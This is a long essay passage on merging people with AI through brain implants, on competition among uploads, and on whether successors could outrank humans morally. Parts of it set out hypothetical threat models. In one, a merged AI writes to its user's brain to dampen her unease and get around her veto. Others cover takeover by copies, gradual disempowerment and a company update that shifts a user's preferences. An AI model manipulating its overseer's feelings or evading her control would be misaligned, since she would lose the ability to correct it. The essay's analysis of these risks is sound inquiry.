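When people type, move or memorise things, the choices that affect the result amount to only about 10 bits per second, according to evidence reviewed in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026). A bit is one choice between two equally likely options. A very fast typist might produce ten characters a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Pressing a key harder adds no bits, because it doesn't change the text. This evidence suggests that the thumbs are not the main obstacle, contrary to Musk's assumption that people have many more thoughts than they can type. An implant could spare the woman the typing, but she would still have to decide what to say.

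*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an objection to this figure by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Deliberate thought matters most here, though, because the woman would use it to accept or reject what the AI proposed. Jiang also grants that the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so the brain might contain a faster stream of plans that nobody has measured.

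An implant could collect more than ten bits per second. It might detect a word its user was only considering, or a movement they were about to cancel. Jiang distinguishes such signals from what a person has chosen to express, which the person must recognise as their own and be willing to endorse.

Bashkansky's story about the headband blurs this distinction. The headband sends the wearer's thoughts to her AI every ten seconds. When she wonders whether a mathematical technique might be useful, an agent starts work on it. When she briefly recalls, while making coffee, what she wants to say to someone at lunch the next day, the AI decides to update a plot for the conversation. She is delighted, and little is at stake. But wondering about something isn't the same as deciding to do it, and she wouldn't want the AI to sell her house because she had briefly wondered whether to sell it.

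Even a perfect link wouldn't make the AI share the woman's aims. The online writer niplav argues in a 2021 review, *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction. Anything a person could tell an AI through an implant, she could probably tell it more slowly with a keyboard. A faster link would help if we knew how to make an AI safe by talking to it, but two people can talk all day and still want different things. The gain from speed would also be temporary. If an implant made the woman twice as good at supervising her AI, a doubling of the AI's capability would cancel that gain.

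Connecting a person to an AI could still have benefits. niplav suggests that the person might follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and spot a bad plan early, or that the AI might learn what she valued directly from her brain. Both would help engineers give the AI her aims, but wouldn't guarantee that they succeeded. After collecting the arguments, niplav valued research on brain interfaces about 1.5 times as highly as before, but still thought other ways of making AI safe were more promising.

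### Would an AI that felt like you be on your side?

niplav also objects to Musk's comparison, on the grounds that the limbic system is not a cleverer agent than the cortex with goals of its own. That seems to reverse the comparison, since Musk's AI takes the place of the cortex. But the comparison has other problems. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither can outlive the other. An AI on a company's computers could carry on perfectly well after the woman died.

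The cortex doesn't always serve the limbic system, either. People frustrate drives that evolution gave them when they diet or use contraception. If the AI treated the woman's wishes the way she treats her craving for sugar, it would satisfy some of them and suppress the rest to serve its own plans.

Being one person doesn't prevent conflict either. A man who pours away his whisky in the morning and buys another bottle in the evening is working against himself, even though both decisions are his.

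Trusting a wish just because it feels like one's own is also risky. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, a review of interviews with patients, mentions a patient who shopped compulsively after deep brain stimulation and later called the shopping "ridiculous". At the time, the urge may have felt like any other wish to buy something. If an AI's suggestions reached the woman as hunches, she would probably examine them less carefully than the same suggestions on a screen.

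If the AI's aims differed from hers, joining it to her brain would put the danger inside her head. niplav points out that a human who can interfere with such an AI's plans is an obstacle to them, so the AI would have a reason to get rid of her or her veto. An implant that could write to her brain as well as read it would give the AI a way to do so. People have no practice at resisting signals sent straight to their neurons, though they have a lot at resisting liars.

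Suppose a woman has merged with an AI that aims to spend her savings on more computers for itself, and she feels uneasy about it. An AI outside her head would have to persuade her, but a merged one might simply reduce her unease. She would then sincerely approve the purchase, and if her brother asked who was in charge, she would tell him that she was.

A read-only implant would prevent this attack, though the AI could still learn from her brain which arguments worked on her. Such an implant would also rule out much of what advocates want. In Bashkansky's vision of 2035, the AI gives its user flashes of intuition, which requires writing to the brain. She would have much less to fear from an AI that already shared her aims, but then someone would have to solve the problem of loyalty before the merger.

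### The slow human part

Even if the AI part were loyal, the woman would make decisions much more slowly than it could. Suppose it faces a thousand yes-or-no choices every second. At ten bits per second, she could settle at most ten of them, and far fewer if she wanted to understand them. The AI part would have to wait for her on the other 990 or decide them without her. Waiting would lose most of the AI's speed, while going ahead would leave her with no say in nearly everything the system did.

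Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that chess is a discouraging precedent for merging with AI. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat programs playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects any similar period for AI in general to end before anyone can merge with it.

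He also doubts that many people would merge by default. He compares merging to implanting swords and guns in people's arms, which surgeons could do but which would be a terrible idea. Joining an AI to a brain would be much harder, and might require so much rewiring that it would be unclear in what sense the brain was still the person's own. The comparison with swords is poor, because people want to be able to put a sword down. Many deaf people are happy with electronic implants that let them hear, and someone with a failing memory might want a memory implant to be just as permanent. The argument from chess is better, because it applies even to people who are eager to merge.

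But a slow part can still be in charge. Jiang describes a person solving a Rubik's cube, who may make only a few choices per second about what to do next. Her spinal cord, muscles and sense of touch handle the rest faster than she could think about it, but we still consider her in charge. In a merged system, she might likewise choose the goals and let the AI decide how to achieve them.

Fingers, though, have no aims of their own and can't work out how to evade her control. She could safely delegate to a very capable AI only if it was loyal, and even then its choice of method would matter. If she told it to make her company more profitable, that choice might determine which employees lost their jobs.

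### What the human still adds

Nobody has built a merged system, but many experiments have compared people working with AI to people and AI working separately. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

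The result depended a lot on whether the humans or the AI performed better alone. When the humans were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

Two tasks from the same experiments illustrate the difference. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the human made the final decision, as the woman would if she kept a veto. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had given an answer, made no clear difference.

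The type of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone at choosing between options, but 0.19 better at creating things such as texts and images. The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 results, so there may be no real effect.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that these experiments mostly used systems older and simpler than today's language models. But Vaccaro's group has since published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers mostly newer AI and finds much the same pattern. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

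Some combinations do beat both partners. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with the language model GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. Working with AI also improved people's own scores on questions the AI couldn't solve. That is encouraging, but GPT-4o is now very old, and a person would probably add less to a current model.

A human can also help without being better than the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of doctors and AI systems did better than either doctors or AI alone. The mixed groups did better because doctors and AI made different mistakes. But these groups combined everyone's answers rather than letting one doctor overrule the AI. People will also have less to correct as the AI makes fewer mistakes.

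These experiments all used tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Nobody can score the woman's decision to have a child or to forgive her brother that way. A client usually knows less about building than her architect, and the house might be better built if she never interfered, but she is the one who has to live in it. Keeping a veto might likewise be worthwhile even if it makes the merged system worse at many tasks. The experiments suggest that her control could reduce the system's performance, which might tempt her to give it up.

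### Patients whose implants advised them

The closest thing to first-hand evidence about merging comes from people with epilepsy whose implants predicted seizures. In an Australian trial, surgeons placed electrodes on the surface of fifteen patients' brains. Software learned each patient's patterns of brain activity and sent warnings to a hand-held device, so the patient could take medicine or get somewhere safe. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the patients for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017).

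Four said the device gave them more confidence or control. One of these, Patient 6, said it was "like an alien at first", but then "it became me". She felt nothing could stop her, which Gilbert and colleagues treat as a possible sign of a distorted view of her abilities. Patient 3, by contrast, had never really seen herself as epileptic, and now a device "was always beeping and always red". She felt she had no control over what she was going to do, and she became depressed again. Patient 4 ignored the warnings and carried on as usual.

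Six interviews can't establish how common these reactions are, and *Narrative Devices*, a later discussion of the interviews, notes that only two of the six were found to have experienced a changed sense of self. The mixture isn't unusual, though. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a review of research on removing brain implants, also lists feelings of becoming a "machine" and of powerlessness alongside a sense of greater ability. Joining a device to a brain evidently doesn't guarantee the feeling of unity that Musk expects. Patient 6 did have that feeling, but her device had no aims for her to share. It gave her warnings, and she decided how to respond.

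Patients can also come to depend on an implant. Rita Leggett, who took part in the trial, had suffered from severe epilepsy since she was three and rarely left the house, according to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*. In *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, she says of her implant, "We were calibrated together. We became one." When the company that made it ran out of money, she had to have it removed, although she had tried to keep it. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), a case report based on interviews over six years, says she was better able to act while she had the implant and suffered lasting trauma after she lost it.

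Participants in such trials often agree in advance to have the device removed. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) argue that this agreement may lose some of its authority once the device has become part of how a person acts, because she couldn't have known beforehand what losing it would be like. They want doctors to ask patients for consent again at intervals, and to treat leaving a study as separate from giving up the implant.

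This seems right for a device like Leggett's, which only gave warnings, so nobody had reason to think it made her want to keep it. But a merged AI might be able to influence its user's wishes. If the woman refused to be separated from hers, her brother couldn't be sure whether the refusal came from her or from the AI.

### Who else could influence the AI?

Leggett's implant was inside her body, but she still lost it when its maker ran out of money. The maker of a merged AI could have much more power over its user. The AI Urban describes would run in the cloud, on distant computers, and whoever controlled them could change it without touching the user's head. An update might make the AI favour the company's other products. Someone using an ordinary assistant might notice the odd recommendations and switch to another, but a merged user might just find that she had started to like the products.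 The company could also raise its prices every year for customers who could no longer think properly without it.

A government could order the company to cooperate. Musk assured Urban that nobody would be able to read a person's thoughts unless she willed it. But according to Jiang, an interface with enough bandwidth could pick up emotions and even words that a person was suppressing. The system's design and the law would determine whether those signals stayed private. If the interface could also write to the brain, a government might use it to calm its critics instead of arresting them. Zhao and Lin note that in November 2025 UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that includes principles to protect mental integrity, but UNESCO recommendations don't bind governments.

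Hackers are the most frightening possibility Tim Urban raises in Wait But Why. He imagines one changing how somebody votes without her ever finding out. He expects a huge brain-security industry to develop in response, and thinks people will find the benefits worth the danger, as they have with cars and the internet. He may be right about the benefits, but people usually know when they have been in a car crash, and often find out when someone has stolen their password. A person whose judgement had been altered might not notice anything wrong, and so would not report it.

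One change to an AI could also affect many people at once. Suppose ten million merged voters use the same AI and are evenly split on a law. If an update makes one in fifty of the law's opponents support it, 100,000 people change sides and the law gains a majority of 200,000 votes. Each of them might be able to give good reasons for switching. Musk's billions of merged people would be a much weaker check on tyranny if a few companies supplied all their AIs.

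### When the system would be acting for her

We could find out which part decides by asking what would happen if only one part changed. Suppose the woman learned something new and turned against a plan. If the system then dropped the plan, her wishes would be making a difference. Now suppose somebody altered the AI's aims while hers stayed the same. If the system began to pursue the new aims and she could neither notice nor stop it, the AI would be deciding, even if she felt in control.

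Asking the merged person wouldn't be enough. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* discusses asking patients whether they feel in control of movements made with a device and whether they trust themselves when using it. These questions are useful for someone with a robotic arm, who can see whether the arm goes where she meant it to, but less useful for someone whose AI could produce the feeling of control.

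A merged system would count as acting for the woman only under fairly demanding conditions. Before connecting the AI, engineers would need good evidence that it shared her aims or deferred to them, because her approval afterwards would be weaker evidence. The AI would need strict limits on what it could write to her brain, so that it could not change the wishes and feelings by which she judged it. She would have to be able to settle important matters at her own speed, even if that slowed the system down. Nobody else should be able to alter the AI without her knowledge and consent.

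She would also need regular periods with the link switched off, when she and somebody not connected to the same AI could review what the system had done. This might be the hardest condition to meet. Leggett's experience suggests that even a temporary separation could be distressing, and after years of relying on the AI, she might not understand its decisions without its help.

If the system met all these conditions, her brother could expect it to treat him about as well as she would with the same power. That would reassure him only if he trusted her with that much power.

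## Would competition turn successors against human interests?

Even if the woman's upload never changes what it wants and always loves her brother, he could end up surrounded by uploads that care nothing for people like him. A population's values can change without any member's values changing, because members with some values may multiply faster than others.

Suppose a hundred uploads work as accountants, and all but one take Sundays off to talk to their unmodified relatives. The one that works on Sundays earns more, so it rents more computers and makes more copies of itself, which also work on Sundays. Eventually, most uploads have no contact with any unmodified person, even though nobody planned this and none of the original hundred became less kind.

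### How fast a small lineage can spread

Suppose a lineage of hard-working uploads makes up 1% of a population and grows by 10% a year, while the rest grows by 5%. At first there are 99 others for every member of the lineage. Each year the ratio shifts in the lineage's favour by a factor of 1.10/1.05, so it makes up half the population after

ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 99 years.

If the lineage doubles every year instead, it grows from 1% of the population to half in about seven years. Copied software could grow faster still. Bostrom (2004) suggests in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a population of uploads might double in days or less, since a copy is an adult as soon as it starts running. A lineage that doubled daily would reach half in under a week. Enhanced humans would spread much more slowly, because their children would still have to grow up.

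This model assumes that growth rates stay constant, that copies inherit the habits that made the lineage grow, that there are always enough computers, and that nobody changes their habits or intervenes. But the other uploads might start working on Sundays to keep up, which would spread the habit even faster, or they might pass a law against it.

A shrinking share of the population isn't always a disaster, either. In the 99-year example, the slower group also grows more than a hundredfold. But if the computers ran out, one group could grow only by taking machines from the other, and the slower group might disappear. Bostrom thinks even the milder outcome would be a terrible waste, because the faster group would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

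How quickly competition would eliminate kindness to unmodified people depends on how much that kindness would slow growth. Suppose two lineages of successors start out equally large. One grows by 10% a year, while the other gives some of its income to unmodified people and so grows by 9%. The generous lineage would take about 500 years to shrink to 1% of their combined size. If those were weekly growth rates, it would take less than ten years.

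### Activities that don't pay

Bostrom describes two ways competition among uploads might destroy what we value. In one, engineers learn to separate an upload's abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload might rent a module to do its arithmetic, then another for language, and finally a third to run its personal life. More efficient competitors would gradually displace uploads who preferred to think for themselves. The result might be a rich and very advanced society in which nobody was conscious.

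In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. Friendship, jokes, music and sport disappear because they take time and don't help anyone earn more.

Bostrom presents both scenarios only as possibilities. If modules work well only with the other modules they developed with, for example, efficient minds would remain roughly human. He argues that we can't infer from the past that evolution will keep producing things we value. People now have far fewer children than they could support, and incomes have risen partly because the economy has grown faster than the population. Uploads that could copy themselves instantly might reverse this by multiplying faster than the economy grows.

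Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that art and humour would survive as ways of showing off. People tell jokes partly to seem clever, much as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy. But many displays in nature serve to attract mates, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying. An upload could also prove its abilities by letting an auditor inspect its software, which might take fewer resources than learning to write poetry. And some displays are just wasteful, such as the feasts at which rival Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed their own property.

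*Technology will destroy human nature*, which is much more pessimistic than Bostrom's paper, compares future minds to viral RNA that the biologist Sol Spiegelman grew in the 1960s. Spiegelman supplied everything the RNA needed to copy itself and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The fastest copiers took over, and the RNA lost most of its length because it no longer needed the rest. Uploads, by contrast, would have to earn money to pay for their computers. They would keep any human qualities that customers or colleagues valued, because uploads that were too unpleasant to work with might not be copied much.

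Competition would also favour merged systems that rarely waited for their human part, which would be slower than the AI. The most successful systems would then be those in which the human made the fewest decisions, even if each merged person intended to stay in charge.

### Hanson's economy of uploads

The economist Robin Hanson has given the most detailed account of how uploads might compete. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he argued that cheap copying would make natural selection a powerful influence on human values again, and would lower wages while total wealth rose. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the resulting society at length ("em" is short for emulation).

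If an upload costs $1 an hour to run and accountants earn $30 an hour, anyone who runs another copy of a good accountant gains $29 an hour. People would keep making copies until the wage was not much more than $1, which wouldn't pay for an unmodified accountant's food and housing. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware and utilities. This would require scanning only about a thousand people and finding a thousand or so useful tweaks to their minds.

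Hanson's uploads are poor but not hungry or ill, and they spend their free time in beautiful virtual worlds. They might work twelve hours of each day they experience. Most are short-lived copies that do one task and then end or retire. They still fall in love and have religions, because Hanson assumes nobody can usefully reorganise a mind beyond a few tweaks. Bostrom's uploads can take their minds apart and outsource the parts, which is the main reason his future is so much stranger.

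Unmodified people would all have to retire. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson expects them to be rich as a group and to get richer fast, because they would own much of the new economy. If the economy doubled every month and a person's investments grew with it, $1,000 would become more than $4 million in a year. But someone with no investments would have nothing to grow and could no longer earn a living.

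The book also assumes that when uploads arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability. That now looks very unlikely, since AI is far ahead of brain emulation. If AI could do accounting more cheaply than any upload, uploads couldn't multiply by working as accountants, and they might have to live on investments too. The argument about wages would still apply, but the workers multiplying would be AI systems.

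Econlib (2016) asks why the employers of Hanson's uploads wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who are content to serve. They might well do so if the choice were theirs. But if uploads could pay for their own copies, selection would also favour those who most wanted copies of themselves, who might be ambitious rather than humble. Humble uploads would be less likely to rob unmodified people on their own initiative, but they might do so if an employer told them to.

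### Could unmodified people keep their investments?

Baum's article in Scientific American calls Hanson's picture too optimistic. Baum thinks that uploads so much cleverer than us should be able to find a way to take all our income, and that we would then go extinct unless they gave us some kind of welfare. *Superintelligence 18*, from a reading group on Bostrom's book, is more optimistic. It argues that humans would do well if they owned some capital, kept most of it and didn't multiply too much, and it calls the risks "not so large".

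Baum doesn't explain how uploads would take the money or why they would want to, but the researcher Carl Shulman had already suggested answers. Shulman and Hanson argued about this online in November 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and comments.

Shulman imagined millions of uploaded copies of a programmer called Alice, running on Google's computers and all expert in one programming language. A new language makes their skills obsolete, and copies of a man called Bob can do the work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay their rent, so Google is about to switch them off. Shulman doubted that they would accept this. They might use politics or violence to get money from those who had it, and many other uploads would help because they expected the same fate.

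According to Shulman, the rich could keep their property only if somebody had a reliable way to make uploads accept their own deletion. But anyone with that much control over uploads could also use them to take over the world. Unmodified investors would be in danger with or without such control.

Hanson replied that people in poor societies have often accepted starvation, slavery and enormous inequality, mostly without a totalitarian government. As he put it, "When life is cheap, death is cheap as well." He also suggested ways to prevent revolts. Owners could introduce better uploads gradually, so that fewer Alices lost their jobs at once, or train the Alices in several skills. They could guarantee each Alice a cheap retirement, running at a very slow speed, or let other Alices own the computers and decide when to switch them off.

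Shulman agreed that such methods might work, but thought this supported his claim that Hanson's world would contain powerful tools of control. Hanson answered that being able to repossess an upload's hardware, as lenders now repossess cars, is far from being able to rule the world. Shulman said he had a detailed account of how a takeover could happen, but that explaining it would take several more posts.

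Hanson seems right that controlling tenants is much easier than conquering the world, so Shulman's dilemma isn't conclusive. But the history Hanson cites is less reassuring for unmodified people than for rich uploads, because past landlords could think as fast as their tenants. If uploads ran a thousand times faster than humans, an unmodified landlord's property would have to survive about a thousand years of upload politics for every year of his life. Hanson himself expects instability in upload society to limit how long humans and slow retired uploads survive.

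Rich uploads would be powerful allies for unmodified investors, because they would also want courts to protect property. That would help unless the law singled out humans. Shulman claimed that most genocides of the previous century involved robbing and murdering an unusually prosperous minority. Hanson thought Shulman was treating war as inevitable, and replied that war is rare and becoming rarer.

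But Shulman also pointed out that unmodified people could lose almost everything without violence. Suppose a trillion uploads each live on 10 cents a day, while eight billion humans receive the same total from investments, or $12.50 each. If everybody voted to share income equally, each person would get about 20 cents. The uploads' incomes would double and the humans would starve, though the uploads might sincerely believe they had made the world fairer.

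### Copies that act together

The Alices might be more dangerous if they didn't mind being deleted. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related uploads whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Such a group could save a copy of a worker at her most alert, perhaps just after a holiday. It would start a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards, so a single holiday could prepare her for a million tasks. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best student and delete the rest. A worker who wanted to go on living would resist both practices, but one who shared Parfit's view of survival might not, because she would see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening.

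Copies of one person could also trust each other unusually well. If the group regularly replaced them with new copies from the same saved state, their aims would have no time to drift apart. Shulman thinks a government could staff an army, a police force and a civil service this way. He also imagines a war in which an attacker destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own population. Ordinary people would consider that a catastrophe, but a superorganism might think the war worthwhile because it could replace the dead with new copies.

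Hanson's reply, Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, questions how large these groups would become. Members of a small team often share values, but members of a nation rarely do, which suggests that values get harder to keep aligned as groups grow. Copies that learn different jobs also change in different ways, and what they have learned may be hard to combine. If the group kept deleting copies to stop them from diverging, it would lose much of their experience. Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits of such groups. For example, an upload could agree before making a copy that the copy would end when it could no longer pay for its computer.

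This is a good reason to doubt that one superorganism would inevitably take over. But a group could endanger unmodified people without including the whole world, and an army of copies would be harder to divide than one made up of strangers.

How the brother fared would depend a lot on whose copies they were. If his sister's upload founded the superorganism, returning to her saved state could preserve her love for him indefinitely. He might be safer with a million fresh copies of her than with one upload that had spent a thousand years in business. But her copies would still have to compete with other groups, and caring about him would help them only if other uploads valued that.

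### Losing influence without a takeover

Unmodified people could also lose power without anybody seizing it. Governments treat citizens well partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. Shulman observed that this selfish reason weakens once people's work is worth less than the food they eat.

Elections might not prevent this loss of influence, which researchers often call gradual disempowerment. If every copy could vote, an upload that doubled its numbers every week would outnumber a hundred million human voters in about six months. If copies couldn't vote, the country would depend on an enormous workforce with no political rights, which would be unstable and possibly very unjust. A country might limit copying or give all the copies of one person one shared vote, but it would have to do so before the copies had enough influence to stop it.

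Each step toward disempowerment could seem sensible. A company might replace its human managers because uploads are cheaper, a city might let uploads run its courts because they work faster, and a political party might seek uploads' support because they donate more money. Human voters could approve of every change and still find that no important institution needed them any more.

### Could anyone stop the process?

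In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may be a past example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. An evolutionary future isn't necessarily bad, since competition also produced much of what we now value.

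Assadi identifies three things that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that were profitable but harmful. Independent countries could agree to restrain themselves. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors, as people on the remote Andaman Islands could before farmers had ships that could reach them. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

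P(no world government) × P(no strong agreement, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

Someone who put these at 60%, 70% and 80% would have to accept at least a 34% chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi doesn't offer numbers, and the chance should be lower if humanity might go extinct first. Dismissing the possibility requires being very confident that at least one of the three will exist.

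Countries already do many things that put them at a disadvantage. For example, many restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suspects that countries can do this partly because they are rich, and partly because technology changes too quickly for the most competitive habits to take over. If growth ended and uploads multiplied until they could barely afford to run, they might be less able to keep principles that put them at a disadvantage.

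Bostrom thinks only a "singleton" could control evolution over the long run. This is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, such as a world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. It could tax efficient but joyless minds rather than ban them, and subsidise uploads who had friends and wrote music. In the first growth example, an annual tax of about 4.5% on everything the fast lineage owned would hold its growth to 5%. But if only one country adopted such a policy, a neighbour that didn't would grow faster, and the competition between uploads would become a competition between countries.

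People sometimes cooperate without a ruler. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves, because each could see if someone had taken his spot. Uploads would be much harder to watch, since somebody could run a thousand illegal copies in a locked building. Hanson thinks that limiting copies would require strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance. He says in Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality* that such coordination is very hard, so competition will continue for a long time and those who won't adapt must decline.

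New technology might make agreements easier to enforce. Shulman suggests that rival powers could form joint inspection teams from copies they each trusted, then restore each copy to its saved state so that it couldn't pass on secrets. Better lie detectors could also help, although better methods of deception could cancel the benefit. Assadi mentions a 2015 programming contest in which the winner wrote innocent-looking code that would cheat a nuclear inspection.

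Kind successors might also protect themselves by competing hard at first and then, once they were safe, spending their wealth on what they cared about. Assadi considers this possible if defence eventually becomes much easier than attack. The plan requires patience, and a lineage that spent centuries focused only on growth might no longer care about what it had set out to protect.

A singleton could be worse than the competition it replaced. Bostrom admits that it might become a permanent global tyranny, and the armies of loyal copies that Shulman describes would make such a tyranny easier to create, as well as making treaties easier to enforce. Waiting to see whether competition turned out badly would also be risky. With enough computers, an upload whose copies doubled in number every day could have a billion of them in a month, and any law passed after that would need the copies' cooperation.

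## What would unmodified people have to fear?

Suppose successors become much more powerful than unmodified people. They might wrong the brother, for example by taking his house because nobody could stop them. Or they might treat him exactly as morality requires, and he might still lose the house because they had a stronger claim to the land. If he fears being wronged, he should hope that successors are fair, but fair successors would still take the house if they had the stronger claim.

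### The prediction of slavery or slaughter

In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, the legal scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) expected that cloning would lead parents to want improved children, who would eventually form a new species. Its members would probably see ordinary people as savages, "fit for slavery or slaughter". Fearing this, ordinary people might kill the new species first. Because of this potential for genocide, the scholars called experiments that alter the species potential weapons of mass destruction.

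A proposed treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, would require member countries to make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with one whose genes had been deliberately changed in a way that its descendants could inherit. No country could join and exempt itself from part of the treaty. Anyone who wanted to modify embryos would first have to persuade the world to change the law.

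Governments have mostly acted separately instead. France and Germany had proposed a United Nations treaty against human cloning alone, but a committee voted 80 to 79 in November 2003 to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society (CGS, 2003). By 2020, more than 50 countries had laws or regulations against heritable changes to the genome, according to the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020). Of these, 29 had ratified the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty.

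The 2002 proposal would not cover most of the successors people now worry about. An upload starts with a scan of an adult's brain, and a merged system starts with an implant, so neither involves a pregnancy. Parents who picked the best of a hundred embryos would not break the proposal's rules either, because choosing among embryos doesn't change their genes.

Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, doubts that enhanced and unmodified people would go to war. There is always a risk that one group will try to enslave another, which is why societies have laws and enforce them. These laws already protect people of very unequal strength and intelligence from each other. Bostrom also expects enhanced people to differ by degrees and to overlap with everyone else, so there would be no obvious way to divide people into two sides. He notes that the tallest 90% of the population don't band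 together to kill the shortest tenth, although they could.

This is a good reply about enhanced humans. Tall people have short friends and short children, and few of them see the tall as a group they should side with. The reply is weaker for uploads, because there would be few cases between an upload and a person with an ordinary brain. Police might also find it much harder to arrest someone who thought a thousand times faster than they did and had copies in six countries than to arrest a tall person. Bostrom accepts that a being capable of taking over the planet would be a special case. Anyone who wanted to create or become one would have a duty to make sure that it was humane.

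### How people treat the less able

A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. Bostrom points out that Western societies have extended full moral status to more and more people, including women, non-white people and men without property. He sees no reason why extending it to successors should take it away from anyone else.

The treatment of people with severe cognitive disabilities is a closer comparison, and their treatment has been mixed. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, notes that they have suffered neglect and cruelty, and sometimes still do. But they are also very strongly protected. Almost nobody would accept killing a severely disabled person to give their organs to several others, while most people would accept killing a chimpanzee of similar mental ability to save one human life. McMahan thinks nobody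 has justified this difference. It suggests that the brother would be much safer if successors thought of him as one of their own, however slow he seemed to them.

The brother might still lose his say in politics. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* observes that adults run democratic institutions that exclude children and that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand. People usually think adults are entitled to do this. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might claim the same right and introduce a system of government that no unmodified person could understand. He would keep his house and his safety but have about as much political influence as a six-year-old has now.

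### Could a successor matter more than you do?

Most people think a person has higher moral status than a sheep, but philosophers disagree about whether a successor could have higher status than a person.

Allen Buchanan doubts that such successors would have a higher moral status than unmodified people in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). In the passages that Agar (2012) quotes in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Buchanan says that anyone who can act for reasons and hold others accountable has the status of a person, however well they do these things. Similarly, someone who barely passes a driving test may use the same roads as someone with a perfect score. A brilliant judge therefore has no higher status than a man who struggles to plan his week, and a successor who reasoned far better than the judge would just be a more capable person.

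Nicholas Agar, also a philosopher, thinks that beings of higher status, whom he calls post-persons, are likely. He agrees that differences within the human range don't matter, but thinks that much larger ones might. Similarly, a language school puts students with slightly different levels of Spanish in the same class, but moves those who know far more into a higher one.

Buchanan objects that nobody can explain what the higher moral status would depend on. Agar replies that we should expect this, because if it depended on a way of reasoning that we lack, we couldn't understand it without being able to reason that way. He therefore argues indirectly, from the three levels we already know: rocks, which have no moral claims on us; animals that can feel; and persons. Mental abilities could improve far beyond ours, and Agar thinks it would be surprising if there were no level above persons.

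Three levels are not much to generalise from. Each step up also involved something new, first the ability to feel and then the ability to reason about what to do. If the pattern continues, a fourth level would require another new ability rather than more of the existing ones.

McMahan takes roughly this position. He suspects that Buchanan is right about merely strengthening the abilities we have, but thinks enhancement might produce new ones. For example, a being might directly experience what somebody else was feeling while keeping its own point of view, which could make it a much better moral agent than empathy makes us. McMahan admits that such speculations prove nothing. Still, he finds the view that nobody could ever rank above us "too congenial to be true". (At least one philosopher has argued the reverse. *Weak transhumanism* cites J. Gray's claim that radical enhancement could lower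 a being's moral status.)

Most of the successors in this debate wouldn't qualify as post-persons. An upload that thought as the woman used to, but faster, would have no new abilities. The beings McMahan has in mind would exceed us by more than we exceed the cleverest animals.

### Who should the firefighter save?

Suppose one of those beings is trapped in a burning building with the brother, and a firefighter can reach only one of them. If Buchanan is right, they have equal status and she might as well toss a coin. If Agar is right, she should save the post-person, just as she would save a person before a cat.

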